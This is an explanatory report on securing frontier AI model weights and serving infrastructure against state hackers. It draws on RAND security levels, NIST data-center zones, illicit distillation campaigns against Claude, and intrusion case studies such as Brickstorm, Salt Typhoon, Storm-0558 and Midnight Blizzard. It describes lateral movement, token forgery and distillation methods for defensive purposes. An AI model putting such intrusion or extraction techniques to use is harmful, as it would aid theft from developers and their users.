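# Protecting frontier model weights and inference infrastructure against state intrusion and lateral movement

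## Model weights, serving systems and the attackers in question

A large trained AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and knows how they fit together can run the model. Frontier models match or exceed the most capable models of their day, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly sell access over the internet and keep the weights to themselves. Running a trained model is called *inference*, and the servers, storage, networks and management software that do it make up the *inference infrastructure*. This arrangement is hard to secure because the weights must stay secret while remaining continuously in the working memory of machines that answer requests from strangers.

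### What a copy is worth, and how big it is

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, argued for guarding the weights above all else because they contain the results of everything costly about a model: the data, the computing time and the improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2024 estimates for models that are now old. Running a model was cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). To use stolen weights, a thief also needs hardware and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND did not expect the need for the architecture to delay a thief for long. It is short, many engineers know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

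A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's control, and the developer cannot recall it. Many safeguards, including filters on requests and replies, usage logs and account bans, are part of the serving system rather than the weights, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the copy, but the attacker can remove them with further training.

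Weights are a discrete file, which helps the defender because a developer can in principle gather every copy onto a few watched machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with a lab's research ideas, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

They are also a large file, and the sum is simple:

$$\text{file size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

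A model with one trillion parameters, a round figure for illustration, takes up two terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or one terabyte at eight bits. A thousand-word reply takes up roughly 6,000 bytes, so the two-terabyte file holds as much data as about 330 million such replies. RAND expected models to keep growing and thought their size would make theft easier to notice. However, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a shift in AI data centers from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, which reduces power use and memory traffic. Halving the number of bits per parameter also halves the amount of data a thief has to transfer.

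### One request through the data center

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as a draft in July 2026. They adapt a map of scientific supercomputers to divide an AI data center into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Their map covers only the computing environment and leaves out the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff.

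The request arrives from the internet in the access zone, at a machine that Guo and Tomlinson call the AI gateway. The gateway counts the user's tokens, applies rate limits and content filters, and picks a server to process the request. It often also logs the request and the reply. None of this requires the weights. The access zone also contains data transfer nodes, which move large volumes of data between the center's storage and outside systems, so bulk traffic through this zone can be legitimate.

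From the gateway the request passes to the computing zone, where servers carry accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly graphics processors) that do a model's arithmetic. The weights are already there, in fast memory packaged with the chip. For each token of the summary, the chip reads weights from that memory again and calculates with them. The weights must be readable at this point because no practical method yet lets a model of this size compute on numbers that stay encrypted throughout. Confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware-protected memory that even the machine's administrator is not meant to be able to read, reduces the number of people and programs that can see the weights, but the chip still works on unencrypted numbers. RAND asked for this protection only at the fourth of its five security levels, and in mid-2024 considered the technology not yet ready for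 production.

The request may never reach the data storage zone unless the model has to look up documents, but a server has to load the weights from there before it can answer anyone. **The weights can be encrypted in storage and on the way to the computing zone.** RAND's lowest security level already includes encrypting the stored file, on a best-effort basis. The second level adds a dedicated system for the keys and forbids moving the weights over unencrypted channels. An encrypted file is then about as safe as its key and the servers allowed to request it.

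The contract does not pass through the management zone either. The systems in this zone schedule jobs, configure the servers and storage, keep the list of who may log in where, and collect logs. They don't need the weights, but they control the machines that hold them. Each server has a small separate processor on its motherboard, called a baseboard management controller, through which administrators can restart the machine, replace its firmware and decide how it boots. These controllers connect to the management zone over a separate network and work independently of the server's operating system. An intruder who controls the management zone can therefore change what the servers run without logging in to them as a user.

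Securing the serving system does not protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. RAND lists five places where weights are kept: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations at customers' own sites. According to *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organization FAR.AI, some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

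### An intrusion in miniature

The vocabulary of intrusion is easiest to learn from a small network. An imaginary company has thirty office laptops and, in a separate room, four servers that run its model and one that stores the weights. A VPN gateway, through which staff log in from home, sits between the company's network and the internet. It is an *edge device*, as a firewall or router in the same position would be. Another server keeps the accounts and passwords, and a second sends updates and settings to every machine. These two form the *management plane*, the systems from which administrators configure and control all the others. Because the IT team is small, the laptops and the model servers all accept the same administrator account, an arrangement called *administrative trust*.

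Now an intruder gains control of the VPN gateway, which holds nothing of value. From there the intruder moves to a laptop, then to the account server, and finally to a model server, logging in with the administrator's password. Moving from the first machine to others is called *lateral movement*. Copying the weights to a computer outside the company would be *exfiltration*.

*Segmentation* means dividing a network into parts and allowing only listed traffic to pass between them. The company could allow only users' requests to the model and commands from the update server to pass between the office and the server room. An intruder on a laptop could then no longer open a connection to the stored weights. An intruder on the update server could still do a great deal, because that server's commands are allowed through. Shared administrator accounts matter so much for the defense of weights because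 they can let someone cross a boundary even when it is working as designed.

Real intrusions follow the same course. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that stole credentials for a VPN appliance at a North African government technology authority. Anthropic believes the group is linked to Russian state espionage. The group used the credentials to take over the central account server and stole data, including more than 300,000 national identity records.

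### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much defense is enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them, and pairs each class with a *security level* (SL1 to SL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

| Class of attack | What stands behind one operation | Matching level |
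|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart it |
| OC2: professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access | SL3 can likely thwart it |
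| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A lab should expect OC4 operations if a foreign service would like to have its weights, and OC5 operations only if those weights are among the few things the state wants most. Judging whether they are depends as much on the value of AI as on hacking.

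The wording in the last column gets weaker further down the table. SL5 requires only a plausible claim of protection, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The levels are also defined by outcomes. RAND lists measures for each level as an estimated minimum and warns that the lists are not a compliance regime, so a developer that has implemented every measure may still fall short of the level.

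### Copying through the front door

A rival can copy much of what a model does without entering its developer's network. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a different, usually smaller model on the answers. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns against someone else's model, usually through networks of fake accounts. In September 2026 it published figures for five Chinese companies that it says targeted its Claude models. The daily averages below are totals divided by days, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity on all 92 days from May to July.

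| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

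The totals are a poor ranking because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic made these attributions itself and competes with the companies it names, but three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued a similar warning the same month. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies held six China-based firms responsible for campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, covers the same warning and also calls distillation an attack.

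All this traffic enters and leaves the data center through the AI gateway, as requests from ordinary-looking customers and ordinary answers to them. Encrypting the stored weights or segmenting the network would not have stopped any of it. Anthropic's countermeasures are identity checks, classifiers meant to detect extraction, and summaries in place of the model's full reasoning.

Stealing the weights gives the attacker the original model, whereas distillation gives only training data for building an imitation. Distillation is also limited to what the public interface exposes. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. But an intruder inside the network could take an unreleased model as easily as a released one. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy, so either route can give strong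 capabilities to actors the developer would have refused.

### No confirmed theft

No state theft of a frontier lab's weights has been publicly confirmed. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither report describes a state operation. More recently, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

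The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A lab might not detect the theft of its weights, or might not disclose it.

Anyone judging the defenses therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Investigations of state intrusions elsewhere show what these attackers do, though on networks that differ from an AI data center. Incidents that AI companies have disclosed are more directly relevant, but they mostly involve other intruders or data other than model weights. Incident statistics show how break-ins usually begin and how long they last, but only for the cases that somebody noticed. Expert estimates cover operations that nobody has seen, but they rest on judgment. Exercises on live and simulated networks can compare defenses, calculations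 can put limits on how fast terabytes can leave a building, and laboratory attacks test whether protected hardware keeps data secret. The main sources on what the labs have installed are engineering designs, the developers' own reports and a few outside ratings.

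## Case reports: intrusions through edge devices

State hackers use firewalls, routers, load balancers and VPN gateways to get into networks, stay there and steal data, according to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026). CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, issued the fact sheet with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

An edge device has to accept connections from the internet, so anyone can try to attack it. It is also hard to monitor. Companies usually install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software on laptops and servers to record what programs do and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. But many edge devices are appliances, closed machines that run their maker's own software and do not support EDR. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, add that companies often lack a complete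 list of their appliances and leave them out of central logging. They work for Google, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for victims.

An intruder on an edge device can also collect logins for machines further inside the network, because staff type their passwords into the VPN gateway and a router carries everyone's traffic. There is no reason to store model weights on an edge device, so the risk to an AI developer depends on how far an intruder can get from one.

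### Brickstorm and the control of virtual machines

From March 2025, Mandiant investigated a series of intrusions at American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and providers of online software. The intruders used a backdoor called Brickstorm, which let them return to a machine whenever they liked. Yoder and colleagues attribute the intrusions to a group they call UNC5221 and to closely related groups, and suspect them all of links to China. The US and Canadian governments say Brickstorm's users are sponsored by the Chinese state. China denies this and has called the United States a "cyber-bully", according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers used Brickworm malware to breach critical US infrastructure*.

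Mandiant could rarely establish how the group first got in. The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average, and by then many victims had deleted their logs from the time of entry. In at least one case, the group exploited a *zero-day*, a flaw that had no fix yet. In several others, Mandiant found the group working from edge devices early on but could not prove how it had compromised them.

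The group's next step is clearer. In multiple cases it put Brickstorm on a network appliance first, then logged in to a VMware vCenter server with a valid username and password that the malware had probably captured. VMware's vSphere software can run many *virtual machines* on one physical server. Each behaves like a separate computer, but its disk is a file. Administrators use vCenter to create, copy and delete these machines, so it belongs to the management plane.

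Control of vCenter let the intruders bypass the security software on the virtual machines it manages. In at least two cases they copied whole virtual machines, including *domain controllers* (the servers that hold the accounts and passwords of a Windows network) and password vaults. They could then open the copied disks and take files. They never switched the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one log that Mandiant published, the copying took under five minutes, and the intruder deleted the copy less than half an hour after starting.

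This technique matters for encrypted weights because a developer may well keep the keys on a virtual machine. If the same console controls that machine and ordinary office servers, an intruder who gains access to the console can copy the key server's disk. Yoder and colleagues advise companies to isolate such vaults and to work with vendors to keep the disk's encryption keys in a security chip on the physical server. A copy of the disk would then lack the key needed to read it.

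The intruders mostly took email and source code. They read the mailboxes of developers and system administrators at some victims, and in multiple cases they logged in to internal code stores with valid accounts and downloaded whole repositories. None of the cases Mandiant describes involved model weights, which are far larger than a typical code repository. But using a captured login on an ordinary web page, as the intruders did to reach the code stores, would work equally well for any weights a developer kept behind the same kind of login.

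Mandiant never saw the group use the same malware sample or control domain at two victims, so a list of known malicious files and domains is of little use against it. The group also watched its victims. At one company, it installed a new copy of Brickstorm after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept the program silent for months.

The appliances' behavior was easier to recognize. An appliance normally contacts the internet from its management address only to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker, and it should rarely log in to a Windows computer. A company can block everything else, which could have stopped the intruders between the appliance and vCenter even if the company had no way of knowing about the zero-day.

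### One victim over seventeen months

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes one intrusion almost step by step. The unnamed victim had a web server in a *demilitarized zone* (DMZ), a buffer network for machines that outsiders need to reach. The intruder entered that server on April 11, 2024, through a small remote-control program that somebody had already planted there. The case shows what can follow once an intruder is on a machine at the network's border, but it does not prove entry through an edge device, because CISA could not determine who planted the program, when or how.

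| Time | Movement | Login used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2024 | Web server to a domain controller in the DMZ | A service account | The DMZ's account database |
| April 12, 2024 | Web server to a domain controller on the internal network | A second service account | The internal account database, including a login that belonged to an outside IT provider |
| Later in April 2024 | Internal domain controller to vCenter | The IT provider's account | Control of the virtual machines, and a place to install Brickstorm |
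| Date not given | Web server to two administrators' relay servers and a sign-on server | Not given | Cryptographic keys from the sign-on server |

Service accounts belong to programs rather than people. They often have wide permissions, and CISA notes that they behave predictably, for example by running a scan at the same hour every day. A service account opening a remote desktop session from a web server is an obvious anomaly, but nobody acted on it in time.

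The victim had divided its network, but the internal network accepted remote desktop connections from the DMZ, so the intruder crossed the boundary with a valid login on the second day. CISA now advises organizations to block remote desktop and Windows file sharing from the DMZ to the internal network and to give service accounts only the permissions they need. Either measure could have stopped the attack on April 12, before the intruder stole the internal account database. The network block would have worked whatever login the intruder held. CISA does not know how the intruder obtained the second service account's login, so limiting that account's permissions looks more dependable than trying to protect the login itself.

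Brickstorm then gave the intruder access until at least September 3, 2025. The program checked whether it was still running and reinstalled itself if not. It encrypted its communications in several layers and disguised them as ordinary web traffic. Some versions also relayed connections, which let the intruder reach other internal machines through the infected one.

The intruder reached the internal accounts in about a day and stayed for nearly seventeen months. A security team that reviews alerts once a week would have been too late to stop the initial access, but would have had about seventy chances to detect the intruder afterwards. For model weights, catching the intruder on the first day matters more, because a developer that discovers the theft later cannot get the copy back.

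### Cisco firewalls that stayed infected after the fix

On September 25, 2025, CISA ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco ASA and Firepower firewalls for intruders. According to the order, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025), an "advanced threat actor" was using zero-days to run commands on ASA firewalls without logging in. It also altered the read-only memory (ROM), which holds code the device needs to start, and the change survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco linked the campaign to ArcaneDoor, an espionage operation that became public in early 2024 and targeted the same kind of device.

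CISA gave the agencies until the end of the next day to list every such firewall and send in copies of the devices' memory (CISA, 2025). Asking for copies made sense because checks run on an infected firewall can be unreliable, and analysts could examine the copies on a clean machine.

The newer Firepower appliances have *Secure Boot*, which verifies the startup code before running it. The directive, as quoted in HSToday's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise*, states that this check would detect the altered ROM. Owners of those models therefore had a defense that did not depend on knowing about the flaw.

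The group also hid a backdoor in the operating system underneath the firewall software. CISA and the NCSC described this backdoor, called Firestarter, in April 2026, and Cisco confirmed that it had survived an upgrade to the corrected software of September 2025 on one device. Security Affairs' *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network* relays CISA's account that the intruders first installed a tool called Line Viper to operate the infected federal firewall and later added Firestarter to keep their access. CISA warned that Firestarter let them return without using the original flaws again. Installing the update alone therefore did not remove the intruders from a device that already had Firestarter.

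CyberScoop reports that CISA discovered Firestarter because its continuous network monitoring picked up suspicious connections from the firewall. A device's owner can monitor its traffic from another machine, without relying on what the device's own software reports. The first break-ins in this campaign happened before any update existed that could have prevented them. Owners could still detect or contain the intrusion afterwards through the startup check, by monitoring traffic leaving the firewall, and by limiting how much of the internal network the firewall could reach.

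Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence division, attributes Firestarter to a group it calls UAT-4356, which it also blames for ArcaneDoor. The Stack's *Firestarter backdoor used for persistence on Cisco boxes in widespread campaign* describes the group as state-backed and reports that the agencies gave no number of victims, and that many may have been infected since September 2025 without knowing it.

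### Salt Typhoon and the routers

The Cisco firewall campaign used zero-days, flaws for which no fix yet existed. The group that the security industry calls Salt Typhoon, which has broken into telephone and internet companies, used old flaws in much of its activity. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by agencies from thirteen countries, covers activity that partly overlaps with this group's. The agencies had seen no zero-days used in that activity, and the oldest of the five flaws they tell defenders to fix first dates from 2018.

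The advisory draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025 (CISA, 2025). The operations go back to at least 2021, and the FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*. The agencies link the activity to three named Chinese companies that supply China's intelligence services, including units of its army and Ministry of State Security.

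The intruders needed to install little on a router because its built-in functions were already useful for spying. They changed its access lists to admit their own addresses, copied passing traffic with its recording tools and set up encrypted tunnels to carry data out. They were particularly interested in the traffic that carries network administrators' logins to their equipment. NSA and its partners describe a case in which the intruders recorded this traffic while the router's settings stored the secret protecting it in an encoding that anyone can reverse. With the recording and the secret, they could have read the administrators' passwords.

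In that case somebody stopped the intruders before they could go further, though the agencies do not explain how. An update for a known flaw, or settings that kept the router's management page off the internet, could have stopped them earlier. Stronger encryption of the stored secret would have made their recording hard to read.

Salt Typhoon may attack a device for its trusted connection to a target network, even when the device's owner is of no interest to the group. No company can solve this problem alone. An AI developer with well-kept firewalls still has links to internet providers, cloud companies and partners. If it trusts traffic because it arrives over a private line, its security depends on the router at the other end.

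The group also hid stolen data in the heavy traffic of busy machines, and in at least one case it moved data back to China through tunnels. Established intrusions normally involved repeated, large-scale theft. The data transfer nodes of an AI data center also carry heavy traffic, and the size of a weight file reveals a theft only where large transfers are unusual.

### The intrusions missing from the record

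Case reports cover only intrusions that someone detected and chose to disclose. Mandiant's average of 393 days therefore excludes intruders who are still inside undetected or who left without a trace. In several Brickstorm cases, the group had removed its malware and investigators found it only in old backups, so a victim without those backups might have concluded that there had been no intrusion.

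Officials hold back some of what they know about these intrusions. CISA representatives would not say directly whether Brickstorm had reached federal agencies, according to The Record's *CISA, NSA warn of China’s BRICKSTORM malware after incident response efforts*. Even the agencies investigating Salt Typhoon lack information about how the attackers first got in, which the Salt Typhoon advisory calls "a critical information gap".

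The reports also leave out successful defenses. If a company's firewall settings had stopped the Brickstorm group at the outset, the company would have had little reason to call Mandiant and might not even have noticed the attempt. The reports can therefore show that an intruder crossed a boundary that allowed remote desktop, and make it very plausible that a stricter boundary would have stopped that move, but they cannot show how often strict boundaries hold or whether the same group would soon have found another way in. Given how quickly the ArcaneDoor group replaced one hiding place with another, it would be unwise to assume that a blocked intruder would have given up.

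### Hardening the edge

The advisories recommend many of the same measures, the most far-reaching of which is a separate *management network*. The owner puts the administrative interfaces of all firewalls, routers and server consoles on a network that neither the internet nor ordinary users can reach. Only a few listed administrators' machines may connect to it. The Salt Typhoon advisory also recommends blocking connections from the management network to the outside, except to listed systems such as the log server. Otherwise an intruder who takes over one device can use its management interface to attack others or send data out.

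Such a network would have made it much harder to move from an infected appliance to vCenter, because a captured password is of little use to someone who cannot open the login page. It does not help if the intruder gets onto one of the listed administrators' machines, so Yoder and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity, besides the password, for every vCenter web login. A management network also does not protect a firewall whose flaw is in a service that the public has to reach.

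Logs should leave the device immediately, because Salt Typhoon erased logs or disabled logging. The agencies recommend sending them over an encrypted connection to a central server where no one can alter them. If logs suddenly stop arriving, that should itself raise an alarm. Companies should keep logs for more than a year, because deleting them after a year would have erased the record of entry in an intrusion of the average length Mandiant found. CISA's victim would have needed to keep them for about 510 days.

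Owners can also check whether the software on a device is still the manufacturer's. They compute its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes, and compare it with the value the manufacturer publishes. The Salt Typhoon advisory recommends doing this for both the stored software and the copy running in memory, since an intruder may alter only one. A check can miss changes to parts it doesn't examine. Secure Boot would have exposed the altered ROM of 2025, but CISA found Firestarter after noticing unusual traffic.

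In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders federal civilian agencies to find and remove edge devices whose manufacturers no longer fix their flaws. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists switches, wireless access points and software-defined networks among the covered equipment, along with firewalls and routers. Agencies have 12 to 18 months to replace unsupported devices, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* describes a series of deadlines over 24 months for the whole program.

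Those deadlines are long compared with the day it took one intruder to reach a victim's internal accounts. Replacing devices also addresses only part of the problem. It removes the old, unfixable flaws that a group like Salt Typhoon can rely on, but the ArcaneDoor group broke into firewalls that Cisco was still patching. And a new VPN gateway will let in anyone with a stolen password, as in the North African intrusion.

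The directive does not bind AI developers, but CISA and its partners encourage private companies to follow it, starting with a full inventory of edge devices and each device's end-of-support date.

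## Case reports: intrusions through vendors and shared administrative accounts

In CISA's seventeen-month case, the intruder took control of the victim's virtual machines with an outside IT provider's account. Such providers often have *standing access*, a login that works at any time, even when they have no job to do. Someone who steals that login looks like a contractor doing routine work.

When a user signs in to an online service, a central identity system checks the password and issues a *token*, a short piece of data that other systems accept as proof of the login. The identity system signs each token with a secret *signing key*. An intruder who steals a token can pose as one user until it expires, but one with the key can create tokens for any user. An intruder inside a software company can also tamper with the next update, which customers trust, or search the source code for flaws.

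### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The most detailed public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to investigate major incidents. The review links the group to China. The intrusion affected 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

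Storm-0558's intrusion into Microsoft probably began with the company's 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, a maker of 5G technology. Microsoft gave Affirmed's engineers Microsoft logins, and it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the laptop that one of them then connected to its network. The intruders captured a login token and reused it to pose as the engineer. They had access to internal documents between April and August 2021, and Microsoft thinks they were looking for information about how it manages its cloud and its identity systems.

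Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer, and had not settled on one when the board finished its review in March 2024. In September 2023 Microsoft had said the key probably left the protected signing system in a *crash dump* (a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails). It later found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement for six months. Microsoft infers the link to the 2021 intrusion because it knows of no other time the group was in its network.

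Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but business mail also accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place, at customers' request, without properly updating the software that told them apart. As a result, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Strong passwords and multi-factor authentication did not help, because a forged token skips the login.

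The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department paid for a premium license that included a log of every access to mail, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar application opened a mailbox. The rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts still investigated when it raised an alert in mid-June. The Commerce Department had no such license and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. Commerce could not review the intruders' earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers who did not pay for them.

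Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key, the group turned to phishing the same mailboxes. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, and other companies' applications that trusted it. The same method would work on a storage service that held model weights and accepted such tokens. Microsoft thinks the group limited its targets partly to avoid detection, and an attacker who wanted a single weight file could be even more selective.

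### From a test account to source code

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected another group in its corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In its first public statement, a week later, Microsoft (2024) said the intrusion began in late November 2023. The group had taken email from senior leaders and from security and legal staff, and seems to have initially been looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

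Microsoft's technical account describes how the intruders got from an unimportant account to the executives' mail:

1. They guessed the password of an old account in a test *tenant*, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. They tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid a lockout, and sent the attempts through home internet connections. The account required no second proof of identity.
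2. They used the account to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more applications, and a new user account that approved these applications in the corporate environment.
4. Through the old test application, they gave the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.
5. The new applications logged in to Exchange Online and collected the mail.

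Like a service account, an application of this kind logs in without a person, so it doesn't have to pass a second identity check. It also keeps working after the company closes the account that the intruder first used. Microsoft did not specify which tenant held the new applications, according to *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz assumes it was the test tenant, because Microsoft would watch its corporate tenant more closely. If so, strict monitoring of the corporate tenant alone would have missed the creation of these applications, but might have detected when they received access to mail.

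In January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems, customers' environments or AI systems. In an update on March 8, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group was using information from the stolen mail to break in elsewhere, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The intruders were also trying passwords or other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft, and made up to ten times as many password-guessing attempts in February as in January. Microsoft still had no evidence of a break-in to the customer-facing systems it hosts, but the update did not mention AI systems.

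An AI developer could truthfully say a week after an intrusion that it had no evidence of access to its weights, then have to revise that statement two months later, as Microsoft had to revise its own. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping all keys and passwords for the weight store out of email.

### Stolen vendor keys and stolen source code

The Chinese espionage group Silk Typhoon began targeting IT suppliers in late 2024. According to Microsoft (2025), it stole API keys, which work like passwords for programs, from cloud software companies and from makers of *privileged access management* products. Companies use these products to control their administrators' logins. Silk Typhoon used the stolen keys to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers, mostly IT companies and state and local governments. It reset a default administrator account, created new users and deleted the logs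 of its activity. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* connects the group to break-ins at the US Treasury.

Silk Typhoon also added its own passwords to applications that a victim's administrators had already approved. As in the Midnight Blizzard case, an old application with broad permissions was more useful to the attackers than a new one that somebody might question. Microsoft therefore recommends checking highly privileged applications for newly added credentials.

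In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft, to read the records that Drift's customers kept at Salesforce, a provider of customer databases. The customers had connected Drift to those records, so the intruders did not have to break into Salesforce itself. Google investigated and did not attribute the thefts to a government at the time, so the case shows how the method works but is not evidence that states use it. Attackers still use the method. In September 2026 Microsoft reported on Storm-3168, its name for cloud attacks driven by AI agents through compromised application accounts.

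The network equipment maker F5 told investors that it had learned on August 9, 2025, of a state-backed intruder in its systems. Its BIG-IP products often sit at the edge of a network and distribute incoming traffic among servers. A CISA directive quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) confirms that the intruder took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about vulnerabilities. *F5 Security Incident*, a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that the stolen documents covered undisclosed flaws and reports that the intrusion was attributed to a China-based espionage group.

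Customers learned of the theft on October 15, 67 days after F5 did. The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025) reports that F5 delayed the announcement at the request of the US Department of Justice and did not reveal how long the intruder had been inside. During those 67 days, an attacker could have studied the flaws before the devices' owners had any special reason to worry.

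F5 found no sign that the intruder had changed its code or updates, and two outside security firms supported this, according to Security Affairs' *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code*. Tampering would have been worse. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in 2020, the SVR hid a backdoor in updates to a network management product, and thousands of customers installed them. Careful management of logins would not have kept that backdoor out, but customers could still limit what the product could reach, as they can limit what a firewall can reach.

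### Which controls would have worked

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the major US cloud companies how they protect their identity systems. Each technical measure the board later recommended was already in use at one or more of these companies, so a company of Microsoft's size could have adopted any of them. The table applies several of these measures, and some common rules for administrator accounts, to the two Microsoft intrusions. The verdicts are inferences from published reports.

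| Control | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys held in hardware | Could have prevented the theft of the key | No effect; the published steps involve no stolen signing key |
| Frequent, automatic replacement of keys | The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 | No effect |
| Short-lived tokens | Little effect; the group could sign new ones | Little effect; the applications could log in again |
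| Narrow permissions | A separate key for each customer would have limited the damage to that customer | Would have stopped the intruders at step 2, in the test tenant |
| Separate administrator tiers and workstations | Might have kept the engineer's account away from sensitive systems in 2021; no effect on forged tokens | Would have stopped step 2 if the tiers covered applications |
| Vendor access opened per task | No effect | No effect |
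| Removal of unused accounts | No effect unless the company also removed old keys | Would have stopped step 1 if nobody needed the account |

A *hardware security module* is a hardened device that stores a key and signs data on request without releasing the key. An intruder who could send it requests might still obtain signed tokens, but only while connected, and could not take the key. The verdict in the table is cautious because nobody knows how the 2016 key was stolen. If a copy existed outside the device, the hardware would have protected only the original. The Cyber Safety Review Board also accepts that these devices may not handle the request volume at every cloud company, and recommends another form of isolated storage where they can't.

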